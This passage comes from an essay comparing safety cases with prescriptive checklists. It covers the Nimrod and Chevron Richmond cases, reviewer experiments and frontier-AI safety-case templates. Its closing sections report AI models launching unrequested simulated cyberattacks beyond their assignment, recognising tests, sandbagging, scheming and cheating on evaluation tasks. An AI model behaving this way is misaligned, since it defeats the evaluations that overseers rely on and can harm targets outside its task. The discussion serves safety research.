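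The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up its safety case with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

The Nimrod had flown successfully for 30 years, and the people writing its safety case treated the task as paperwork. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's summary, which calls the work a "tickbox" exercise. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Nobody had properly assessed the fatal hazard, which was among these: H73, a fire around the duct that carried hot air through the aircraft.

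The reviewers passed the Nimrod safety case partly because they had wrong information. In 2004 BAE Systems gave ministry officials and QinetiQ a "misleading impression" of its assessment of the hot-air pipes, according to a press report preserved in News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*. An independent adviser was of little use, because it relied on the company that wrote the case for information and did not discover that the information was wrong. The wing commander who signed off the case also did not check it carefully, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

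Nimrod is partial evidence for checklists. An inspector with a single checklist item, such as "the manufacturer has classified and closed every hazard", would have stopped this safety case without knowing anything about aircraft. But a manufacturer under pressure to finish could also have marked the hazards as closed without doing the work, and the inspector would then have needed to judge the engineering to notice.

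The *London Review of Books* article compares Nimrod with a butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of food poisoning. Like the meat processors described earlier, he had a written plan for controlling contamination. The plan listed hygiene awards he did not have and cooling times that were physically impossible. It also did not cover the handling of products he bought in, and errors in that handling caused the outbreak. The inspectors who visited him noticed none of these problems.

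Haddon-Cave condemned the military's culture of "paper safety". He wanted "risk cases" instead, which would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite", according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. "Home-grown" is probably the most important principle, because people who operate a system are better placed than a contractor to notice when a document about it is wrong. The ministry kept safety cases but set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying independently, according to DE&S, the ministry's procurement arm.

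Risktec, a safety consultancy, defends safety cases by pointing out that the armed forces had introduced their regime only in 2002. Haddon-Cave (2013) himself describes the deeper causes as organisational and managerial in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. The same organisations would have been responsible for a checklist.

AI developers could easily make the same mistake in reasoning. A developer whose earlier models have served millions of people without a catastrophe may conclude that the next model's safety case is a formality. Thirty years of safe flying was better evidence because the aircraft had stayed much the same, but it still misled the people who relied on it.

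### The dispute after the Chevron Richmond fire

American refineries, by contrast, have worked since 1992 under a federal standard that requires them to analyse hazards, write procedures for managing changes and carry out a dozen other tasks. The standard was meant to be goal-based, but staff at the US Chemical Safety Board found that in practice it rewards companies for completing activities. For instance, a refinery must analyse its hazards at least every five years, but it does not have to reduce the risk to any particular level.

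On 6 August 2012, a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A cloud of flammable vapour engulfed 19 employees and ignited. All escaped without serious injury, but about 15,000 people in the area later sought medical treatment. Chevron's own specialists had repeatedly recommended replacing the pipe with a more resistant steel. In 2006, the company carried out the required review of a proposed change to the piping, but it limited the replacement to a small section and left in place the part that later burst. The state never cited Chevron for narrowing the review.

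This is probably the clearest example in the record of a company that complied with required steps and left the hazard in place. A safety case might not have prevented the pipe's failure. Chevron could have argued that inspections made replacement unnecessary, and a reviewer would have needed to know enough about corrosion to disagree. A more specific rule might also have worked. Before its staff proposed safety cases, the CSB had recommended that California require refineries to review how their equipment can deteriorate, a step an inspector can check.

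The staff nonetheless proposed that California regulate refineries through safety cases, and the board met in Richmond in January 2014 to vote on the proposal. KQED's *US Chemical Safety Board Delays Decision on Safety Regulations* (2014) reports that the oil industry opposed it. A policy adviser at the American Petroleum Institute wrote that safety cases would add complexity and uncertainty without guaranteed benefits. Writing less than two years after the fire, the president of the Western States Petroleum Association warned against disrupting programmes with a long record of success.

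In Britain, by contrast, Oil & Gas UK, a trade association whose members included Shell and Exxon, defended the safety-case regime in 2011 when European officials proposed changing it. A Shell representative told the CSB in 2010 that the company had used safety cases worldwide since 2002. Companies that have already paid for a system and learned to work with it have less reason to fear it, and perhaps some reason to protect it. The industry's support in Britain and its opposition in California are therefore both only modest evidence about whether safety cases work.

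A more serious objection came from people who wanted stricter regulation. They argued that a safety case regime in the United States would amount to self-regulation by industry. CSB staff cited *Lessons from the North Sea*, a 2011 article by the American law professor Rena Steinzor, as an example of this criticism. Critics added that the country lacked the will to give regulators the money, powers and expertise they would need. The staff largely agreed that regulators would need these. Without a competent regulator, they wrote, a safety case is a "lifeless document sitting on a shelf" and the criticism becomes valid. They believed that California was now willing to pay for such a regulator.

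They also replied, fairly, that the existing system had the same weakness. The refinery workers' union in Richmond told the CSB that the industry was already setting the rules and monitoring itself. The American rules also did not require companies to publish their hazard analyses, whereas many safety-case regimes require them to publish at least a summary, although critics thought safety cases too secretive.

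Another doubt was whether the system would work without strong unions, since British law gives elected safety representatives a role in it. The staff answered that 11 of California's 15 refineries (73%) were unionised, compared with a rate of 25.8% for Britain. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts refineries and the second counts workers across a whole country. But the California figure does show that workers at most of the state's refineries had a union through which they could take part.

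The chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, cast the only vote to adopt the staff report. The other two members voted to delay it by 120 days. One of them, Beth Rosenberg, said she was 90% sure she wanted to change the American system but wanted to do so "from a position of strength".

In November 2014 the board unanimously approved a final version of the report. CSB (2014), the board's announcement of the report, asks California to strengthen its existing rules and never mentions safety cases. But Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB releases final report on Chevron Richmond refinery fire* reported that the board had repeated its call for a safety-case regime. The recommendations in the announcement include much of what such a regime contains, such as a target for reducing risk, analysis of whether safeguards work, and inspections by qualified staff.

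California adopted some parts of the safety case for its refineries. Thompson reported in *Despite CSB Vote, Parts of ‘Safety Case’ Will be in State Refinery* that state officials still expected to do so after the CSB's January vote. Their draft rule of September 2014 required refineries to reduce risk "to the greatest extent feasible", which is close to ALARP, and to review how their equipment could deteriorate. The final rule took effect on 1 October 2017.

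In March 2026 the CSB accepted that California had carried out its recommendation on measuring how well refineries control major hazards, one of nine it had made to the state (Messer 2026, *Board Action Report*). Refineries now submit these measurements every year on a public form, and state inspectors have added questions about them to their audit checklists to enforce the change.

California thus adopted part of the British system. Its refineries must meet a goal and do more analysis, but the changes the CSB listed do not include the system's central feature, which bars a company from operating until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Moure-Eraso had complained that American companies have "a default right to operate", and the industry had more to lose from giving up that right than from taking on new duties.

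### Automated driving

The closest recent parallel to frontier AI is probably automated driving, where the software also learns from data and companies cannot test it in every situation it will meet. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, asks the maker of a self-driving vehicle for a safety case but sets no pass mark for how well the vehicle must drive. It contains long lists of topics for the safety case to cover, so that an assessor can see what the author has left out. A gap like the one in the butcher's plan would be easier to spot with such a list.

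The United Nations' vehicle rules combine the two approaches more fully. UN Regulation No. 157, also from 2020, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver does something else. The manufacturer must explain why the system is free of unreasonable risk, and the approval authority audits that explanation. The car must also pass prescribed track tests. If it asks the driver to take over and gets no response, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before beginning an emergency manoeuvre to stop.

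The regulation also shows how prescribed limits go out of date. It originally limited such systems to 60 km/h, and governments had to amend it in 2022 to allow up to 130 km/h. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation on automated driving that again requires both a safety case and tests.

These rules are too new to have much of an accident record, so they are more useful as templates than as evidence of success. But a track test is easier to design for a car than for a general-purpose AI model, because people agree that a car should stay in its lane and an examiner can see whether it does.

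### Accidents that did not happen

In 2011 the safety engineer Nancy Leveson published a critique of safety cases, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She complained that supporters of safety cases offered mostly opinions and little data. She also warned of the motivated reasoning that Greenblatt fears in AI, and wanted analysts to look for ways a system could be dangerous.

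In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson concedes that major accidents are rare and that it is hard to prove a safety case prevented one. He finds most of Leveson's recommendations sensible but says that experienced practitioners already accept them and that mature regimes, such as the British one, have mostly put them into practice. Nimrod does not really refute him, because the military regime was new. The neglected maintenance in the North Sea is harder to reconcile with his reply, because HSE found it in one of the most mature regimes in the world.

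Mark Sujan and colleagues compared six British industries in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016). They suggested that hospitals might do best to use safety cases to set out their risks, rather than to show a regulator that the risks are acceptable. They also noted the criticism that safety cases had sometimes encouraged the box-ticking they were meant to replace.

Even 30 years without a disaster can be weak evidence that safety cases work, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that an industry without safety cases has a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha once every 30 years on average, and that safety cases, if they work, cut this rate by 70%. The chance of 30 years without a disaster is then about 37% if safety cases do nothing (e⁻¹) and 74% if they work (e⁻⁰·³). Someone who began by thinking both possibilities equally likely should be only about 67%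 confident after those 30 years that safety cases work. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 126 years without a disaster. Both figures assume that nothing else about the industry changed.

The timing of reforms makes such comparisons even less reliable. Governments tend to adopt safety cases straight after a disaster, as Britain did after Piper Alpha and the Australian state of Victoria did after an explosion at a gas plant in Longford killed two people in 1998. Safety will probably look better in the years after an unusually bad event, whatever the government does.

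Regulators can learn faster by counting smaller failures. HSE's database records more than 4,000 leaks from North Sea installations since 1992, enough to see a trend within a few years. A regulator of frontier AI could similarly require developers to report safeguard failures that harmed nobody. It would have to choose carefully which failures to count, because small failures do not always have the same causes as large ones. The injury table above leaves out the 167 deaths on Piper Alpha, and a company can reduce falls and crushed fingers without reducing its risk of losing a platform.

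## Experiments on how well people judge safety arguments

Accident records can take decades to show whether safety cases work. A quicker test is to give people safety arguments and see whether they notice the flaws. Such studies could help estimate how many persuasive but wrong safety cases reviewers would catch. The result of the hypothetical comparison with checklists above depended on that number. There are few such studies, and most are small.

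### Two reviewers and three safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases. They chose cases that a reader could follow without specialist knowledge. Two of the researchers read each case separately, marked any reasoning they thought faulty and noted why. They then agreed which of their comments described real fallacies.

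| Safety case | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Burying radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Running European air traffic as one system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Each reviewer found only about 60% of the 45 fallacies, and they had just 8 in common, but after discussion they accepted all 45 as real. The overlap was low partly because one faulty inference appeared 15 times in the first case and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. Even if that inference counts as a single flaw, both reviewers found only 5 of the remaining 31 flaws, or about one in six.

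There were probably more flaws that neither reviewer noticed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same method can be used here. Reviewer A found 24 of the 31 flaws, reviewer B found 12, and both found 5, which implies about 58 in total (24 × 12 / 5), so they would have missed about 27. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every flaw was equally easy to find and that one reviewer finding a flaw made the other no more or less likely to find it, whereas reviewer A, who had more training in logic, found a greater variety of fallacies.

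Some of the flaws were quite basic. The first safety case claimed to have direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of its four premises were only that somebody had specified parts of the training. The third safety case argued that European airspace would be safe because each region would be safe. Both reviewers noticed that this ignored what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to another controller in the next region.

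The waste case was by far the most convincing, but it assumed that people who disturb the site in the future will have technology at most moderately better than today's. Greenwell and colleagues admit that it is hard to see how anyone could avoid such an assumption. An AI developer makes a similar assumption when it tests a model with the software tools available that month.

The study had only two readers. Greenwell and colleagues wanted a fuller list of fallacies and did not set out to measure how well the readers agreed. They examined the form of the arguments, and a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad. They also assumed that safety arguments contain no deliberate deception, which a regulator can't assume. They left wishful thinking out of their final list of 33 fallacies because nobody would write it down, but it is close to the motivated reasoning that Greenblatt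 fears.

Material for larger studies is hard to find because companies keep most safety cases confidential. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a search of papers from 2004 to 2024 that ended with six safety arguments from ten papers, including some that the researchers wrote themselves.

### What practitioners report

NASA paid for two reports on assurance cases, a term that covers arguments about security and other properties as well as safety. In *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) describe twelve uses of assurance cases in various industries and review methods for evaluating them. Their second report, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), is about how effective assurance cases are.

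*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) lists seven claims from the second report, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and that they allocate responsibility better. Support for these claims came from published literature, very little of it systematic, and from interviews in which people described their own practice. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". They work at the University of York, where Goal Structuring Notation originated, so they have no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

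They also think the right question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, not simply whether they work, because a safety case takes money and effort that a company could spend on other safety work. The alternatives they name include a highly prescriptive standard for one industry.

### Diagrams, tables and defeaters

Many engineers favour diagrams because readers can see how each claim depends on the evidence. Few controlled experiments have tested whether diagrams help reviewers find flaws. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) instead ran a controlled experiment on whether the choice of notation influences how people structure the arguments they write.

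Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that in earlier computer security experiments, master's students understood risks better from tables than from icon-based diagrams. *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models* (Volden-Freberg and Erdogan, 2019) found that people understood written and graphical notes on risk equally well, but spent on average 23% less time on each task with the graphical ones. These experiments tested comprehension, and a reviewer who understands every box in a diagram may still not notice that one is missing.

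Greenwell's results are also inconclusive. The reviewers found 2 fallacies in 22 pages of prose about nuclear waste and 43 in 11 pages of diagrams about air traffic. Diagrams may make bad reasoning easier to see, or the air traffic arguments may have been worse.

The evidence on searching for defeaters is a little more encouraging. Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2026) used eliminative argumentation, in which engineers list reasons to doubt each claim and then try to eliminate them. It helped them identify doubts about a system's reliability that its documentation had not detailed, at a cost they call negligible compared with the cost of developing the system. But this is a single case study without a comparison group, so another careful method might have turned up the same doubts. The four people who wrote the case were also experienced, and three of them work for a firm that specializes in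 such cases.

### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator who has read a safety case still has to decide whether it is convincing enough. The simplest way to put a number on this is to multiply the probabilities that the premises are true. By this measure, a long argument can be weak even if every step looks strong. If a conclusion depends on ten independent premises and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, she should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To be 95% sure of all ten, she would have to be about 99.5% sure of each.

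The result depends heavily on whether the premises are independent. If all ten are true or false together, say because they rest on the same test, she can be 95% sure of the whole set. If at most one can be false at a time, she can be only 50% sure.

When safeguards back each other up, protection is lost only if all of them fail. If three safeguards each fail 20% of the time and fail independently, all three fail together only 0.8% of the time, but a common cause could raise that to 20%. For an argument that relies on such safeguards, a reviewer's time is best spent looking for something that would defeat them all at once.

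Researchers have proposed more elaborate calculations since the 1990s. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them for NASA. Five use Bayesian networks, which connect statements by conditional probabilities. Six let the analyst record how uncertain she is as well as how much she believes, and the last takes a weighted average. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' own examples where they could, and then changed the inputs. For nine of the methods, they found inputs that gave implausible answers. They could not test the other three this way, because two had no example they could reproduce and the third had one they could not usefully vary.

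In one example, an argument concluded that a system was safe because its engineers had eliminated the hazards they had identified. Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the engineers had found all the hazards from 99.9% to 0.1%. The calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%, which is too high if the list of hazards is almost certainly incomplete.

Another method scored an argument that covered 21 hazards. When the evidence on one hazard became very poor, the score for the whole system fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence on the others masked it. Graydon and Holloway then combined 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score dropped to 0.08. If a regulator used this method, a developer could raise its score by splitting the hazards it had already dealt with into smaller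 ones.

A third method assessed the frequency and severity of failures separately. It could not distinguish a system whose worst failure was among its rarest from one whose worst failure was its most common, although the second was roughly a million times as risky.

Graydon and Holloway object that the inventors of these methods had mostly offered only one plausible example each as evidence, and that people may trust a precise figure more than they should. They do not claim that probability theory is at fault or that the methods could never be useful. In a survey supporting one method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed after a presentation that it would lead to more accurate assessments, and the other 8 neither agreed nor disagreed. But the experts had no data on the method's accuracy, and people in surveys sometimes give the answer they think the researcher wants.

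Only one of the twelve methods came with an experiment. Cyra and Górski tested their method by asking 31 master's students to rate their confidence in steps of arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student rated the same step twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the kind of step. The method's ratings differed from the students' by about as much. Graydon and Holloway call this result encouraging but note that Cyra and Górski apparently used the same ratings to set up the method and to test it, and that the students may have been wrong. A difference of one point on a five-point scale could easily decide whether a regulator accepts a safety case.

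### Assurance 2.0

In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance*, Rushby (2017) asks how anyone can know that a claim about a system is true. He begins with Plato's idea that knowledge is justified true belief. Only someone omniscient knows which beliefs are true, so engineers can at most justify theirs.

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for assessing confidence in a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can capture confidence, and they approach it from three directions. A reviewer first asks whether the evidence and the argument together justify the claim. She then searches for defeaters and has to answer each one. She records any she can't fully answer as residual doubts, and someone has to decide consciously whether to accept them. The case succeeds when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. The reviewer estimates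 probabilities last, and only for arguments that are already sound. Bloomfield and Rushby think these estimates are mainly useful for less critical systems, where a company might accept less confidence in return for less work.

In the ten-premise example, a reviewer using Assurance 2.0 would ask what accounts for the remaining 5% of doubt about each premise, rather than simply multiplying the 95% figures. Asking this seems more likely to lead to an improvement in the system.

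The method does use probability to weigh individual pieces of evidence, by asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In the fictitious hospital trial, none of the 30 volunteers with the model succeeded. Suppose this result was certain if the model was harmless. If a harmful model would give each volunteer a 9.5% chance of success, the result is about 20 times likelier with a harmless model than with a harmful one. If a harmful model would give each only a 2% chance, the result is only about 1.8 times likelier (1/0.98³⁰) and is hardly evidence at all. How strongly the trial supports the claim that the model is harmless therefore depends on what kind of harm the reviewer has in mind. Barrett and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of weighing on a real case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They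 valued the discipline but found the outputs "not directly useful".

The weak point of Assurance 2.0 is the search for doubts. Each of Greenwell's reviewers could have answered every objection in his own notes and still left at least 18 accepted fallacies unaddressed. Reviewers may therefore conclude that "no credible doubt remains" because they can't think of any more objections, even if the argument is flawed. It would help to have several reviewers work separately before comparing notes, and Greenwell's figures suggest that even a second reviewer adds a great deal.

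### Language models as reviewers

Adding reviewers costs money. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues complained in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2016) that manual reviews require expensive expertise, and they wanted software to find the fallacies. Researchers now use language models for this. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) is an early example that used a much weaker model than current ones.

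*LLMs as Judges* (2025) contains instructions for a model that reviews arguments written in Goal Structuring Notation. Under one criterion, the model must look for statements that are not truly independent of each other, support with little relevance to the main goal, and parts of the argument that a small change would undermine. The model links each problem to a particular statement, describes the problem and suggests an improvement. It also lists possible defeaters next to the statements they would defeat. This format is sensible because a person can check each complaint without trusting the model's overall verdict.

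An error rate for such a tool means little without a reliable answer key, and Greenwell's study shows how hard it is to make one. If researchers had used reviewer B's notes as the key, a model that found exactly the fallacies reviewer A found would have scored 8 out of 26. Its other 19 findings would have counted as false alarms, although both reviewers later accepted all 19 as real. Low agreement with one expert may therefore mean either that the model is poor or that the expert missed fallacies. Researchers would get a better key by planting known flaws in sound arguments.

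False alarms matter as well as missed flaws. In a hypothetical safety case with 200 steps, 10 of them flawed, a model that flags 80% of the flawed steps and 10% of the sound ones would produce 27 flags, 8 of them correct. Checking 27 steps is much less work than checking 200, so the model would be useful, but the reviewer would have less reason to read the unflagged steps, which contain the other two flaws.

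The developer can use the same model as the regulator. If it runs the tool on its own draft and fixes everything the tool finds, the regulator's run will find almost nothing, and the remaining flaws will be ones the model can't detect. The regulator would then learn more from a different model or a person. Systematic bias in the tool would weaken the review in a similar way, and *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers have paid limited attention to bias in automated evaluation. It adds that a tool's ability to explain its judgements is important when a language model has also written all or part of the case.

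Habli and his co-authors suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their system better. A developer that has an AI model write its safety case could lose this benefit without anyone noticing a difference in the document.

### The same test for checklists

Checklists should face the same two questions: whether different inspectors reach the same result, and whether a system that passes is really safer.

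Checklists probably have an advantage wherever an item needs no judgement, such as keeping logs for twelve months. But many items in real standards are less clear-cut. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires reviews and analyses to ensure that the software's high-level requirements satisfy those of the wider system. An inspector can easily confirm that a review took place, but deciding whether it was any good takes the same kind of judgement as assessing a safety case. The standard also allows other methods if the certifiers agree to them. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, mention anecdotes about lenient assessors, which they take as a sign that people interpret and apply standards differently.

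Agreement alone is also of little value. Graydon and Holloway point out in their study of confidence methods that an analyst who always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable. One method they tested scored a company's record of hazards with four questions, including whether someone independent had verified it and whether there was information on the staff's competence. They imagined one incompetent engineer writing the record and another checking it. The pair could get top marks on every question, because even evidence of their incompetence would count as information on staff competence.

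On the second question, there is about as little evidence for prescriptive standards as for safety cases. Graydon and Holloway find little compelling evidence that standards for safety-critical software work overall, even though aviation, which relies on them, has an excellent safety record. That record may be due to careful companies rather than to the standards they follow. No requirement in DO-178C, the aviation software standard, directly measures how the software affects safety. A standard that worked for earlier systems may also be less effective for newer ones with more complex software or more autonomy.

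They do describe ways a standard could help even if its individual items prove little. It might keep incompetent companies out, or give certifiers a way to demand a safer design. A safety-case requirement could also do both.

A regulator could compare the two instruments directly by taking a set of AI systems with known faults, writing a safety case and a completed checklist for each, and giving the safety cases to one group of officials and the checklists to another. The share of faulty systems that each group rejected would replace the invented numbers in the earlier illustration. Including some sound systems would show how often each group raised false alarms. The hardest part would be planting faults as difficult to find as the ones a developer's own staff have missed.

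## Safety-case templates written for frontier AI

Researchers would need realistic AI safety cases to run a comparison like that. They have begun to draft templates, which are rough arguments that a developer can fill in for its own system, and sketches, which are best guesses at the argument for a particular system. The UK AI Security Institute wants this work to start long before anyone can write a full safety case, partly to find out what research is missing.

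Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types. An inability argument, like the main one in the hospital example, relies on the model being unable to do harm even without safeguards. A control argument relies on the developer's restrictions, and a trustworthiness argument on the model behaving well although it could do harm. A deference argument relies on the word of another AI system that people have found credible. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the types in this order as models become more powerful. They rate inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but expect them to fail for very capable models, because a model that could do half of the economy's mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities too.

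### The cyber inability template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) developed an inability argument for cyberattacks. They chose this type of argument because it is the simplest and because developers already relied on it, often implicitly.

The top claim is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't define "unacceptable" numerically because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical threshold reliably. They separate known kinds of attack from novel ones. For the known kinds, the developer writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as the energy supply. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this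 attacker to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

A developer can't test this on a real power station, so it uses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that should predict success at the real task. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests whether the model can discover weaknesses and another tests whether it can exploit them, and each has a pass mark set at the apprentice's level.

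The developer then runs the tests in several ways. Volunteers might work with the model in a chat window, or the model might use software tools, either alone or with occasional hints from a person. If the model stays below both pass marks every time, the developer can reason back up to the top claim. The model cannot do the proxy tasks, so it cannot turn the analyst into an apprentice. If that was the easiest way to do serious harm, the model should be no help with harder ones.

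Every step of this reasoning depends on an assumption.

| Step | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate known from novel attacks | The developer will notice a novel attack and stop it in time | The harm spreads too fast, or the developer is reluctant to withdraw a profitable model |
| Choose the risk models | They include the easiest ways to do serious harm | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
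| Choose proxy tasks and pass marks | A model that fails the tasks would also fail at a real attack | The developer picks tasks its model does badly, or skills combine in ways that separate scores don't show |
| Choose the ways of testing | They cover how attackers would use the model | An attacker builds a more capable agent from the model than the developer tested |
| Run the tests | The scores show everything the model can do | Attackers have better tools or private training data, or the model underperforms on purpose |

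The template includes the claim that the model poses no risk of a novel attack. Goemans and colleagues support it with evidence that the developer monitors for such attacks, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and can take the model offline quickly. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. The gap is substantive, because the evidence only covers what the developer would do after it saw a new threat. At best, it shows that the damage would stay small. It does not show even that for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take back the copies.

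Reasoning from easy attacks to hard ones is also doubtful, because a model's usefulness depends on who is using it. A model might be useless to an analyst who cannot tell its good advice from its bad, yet save an expert weeks of searching through code. The template also covers only increases in skill. A criminal who already has the skill could use a model to attack a thousand small firms instead of ten, and the developer's claim about the analyst would still be true. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and call for research on the number of attacks as well as their sophistication.

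Setting the pass marks requires knowing how well real non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. The best way to find out is an experiment, but volunteers lack the motivation of real attackers, and it is hard to say which way this biases the result. Unmotivated apprentices score lower, which lowers the pass mark and makes the test stricter, but unmotivated non-experts get less help from the model, which makes the model look safer. Goemans and colleagues accept that an inability case is less credible without reliable data of this kind.

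The last assumption in the table takes the most work to defend. The developer has to draw out the model's full ability with better prompts, software tools and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Goemans and colleagues say it should ideally stop only when no known method is likely to bring a large improvement. Fine-tuning can still miss an ability, for instance if the model could do the task by a method the examples don't show.

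Goemans and colleagues answer several of these defeaters by setting the pass marks low. Clymer and colleagues similarly want a margin of safety, which a developer can measure by testing the model on easier versions of the same tasks. This is sensible, but the right size for the margin depends on how much attackers could improve the model, which the developer doesn't know. Goemans and colleagues also assume, without offering evidence, that they have identified all the main reasons a test might understate a model's ability. They call this kind of uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases.

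### Inability arguments expire

Early work on AI safety cases relied heavily on inability, the argument that a model lacks the capabilities to cause serious harm. Buhl and colleagues used this argument in their 2024 sketch of a safety case for a model of that time, listing capabilities the model must not have. They did not claim that such a case would be sound. That year, Goemans and colleagues still described cyberattacks by an AI system acting on its own as speculative.

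That is no longer true. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated a model as "High" on its own scale of cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" level. The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated software supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

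An inability argument has to hold with the safeguards off, so OpenAI could hardly make one for Astra about cyberattacks. It would have to rely instead on its safeguards, limits on who can use the model, or the model's behaviour. The cyber template is now mainly useful for weaker models.

The template could still help a regulator sort models. Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer can easily show that a model has a dangerous ability by demonstrating it. Showing that the model lacks the ability is much harder. The template's tests are therefore better at showing that a developer needs a different argument than at proving that it doesn't.

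A model can also gain capabilities after release that its safety case did not cover. Users may build better software around it, as in the hospital example, retrain it if they can download it, or teach it something new if it learns from conversations. Clymer and colleagues would approve a model only for a fixed period and monitor it throughout. This works only if the developer has kept the model's weights secure, because otherwise the developer cannot withdraw the model when the safety case fails.

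### What the test results can support

Even recent test results may not support the claim a developer wants to make, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported on an experimental training run in which the rate of such recognition rose from 2% to 20.6%.

A model can recognise a test without sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought then-current models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, and they considered it less relevant to a safety case that covers only misuse by people. Sandbagging is a bigger problem for inability arguments about scheming, which claim that a model cannot secretly pursue its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* discusses the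 argument of this kind that Google DeepMind made for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Trustworthiness arguments are also vulnerable to sandbagging, because they use a model's behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour in use.

How much this matters depends on how often a model recognises a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of tests but always behaves well when it recognises one. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, it would misbehave in about 1.3% of real cases (1/0.794), only slightly more than in tests. If it recognises 95%, it would misbehave in 20% of real cases. The 1.3% estimate is probably too low, because a model may most easily recognise the tests that offer an obvious chance to misbehave. It may also recognise a test without showing it.

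Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research as an example of the risk reduction a safety case could include. In that result, a training method cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A reviewer would need to ask how much of this drop came from better behaviour and how much from the model detecting the test.

The choice of scoring rule can matter even more. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR had said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the two larger figures are well above that limit.

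A safety case might depend on the model failing at tasks longer than a 40-hour working week. The lowest of the three figures would support that case, and the other two would defeat it. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when judging whether a company could trust the model with honest work. It makes less sense in an inability argument, because a model that cheated may still have been able to do the task properly, and because finding a way round a test is uncomfortably close to hacking.

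In a safety case, the developer chooses the scoring rule and has to defend it. A checklist would stop developers from picking the most flattering score, because the regulator would choose the rule beforehand, but only if the regulator had foreseen how much cheating would matter.

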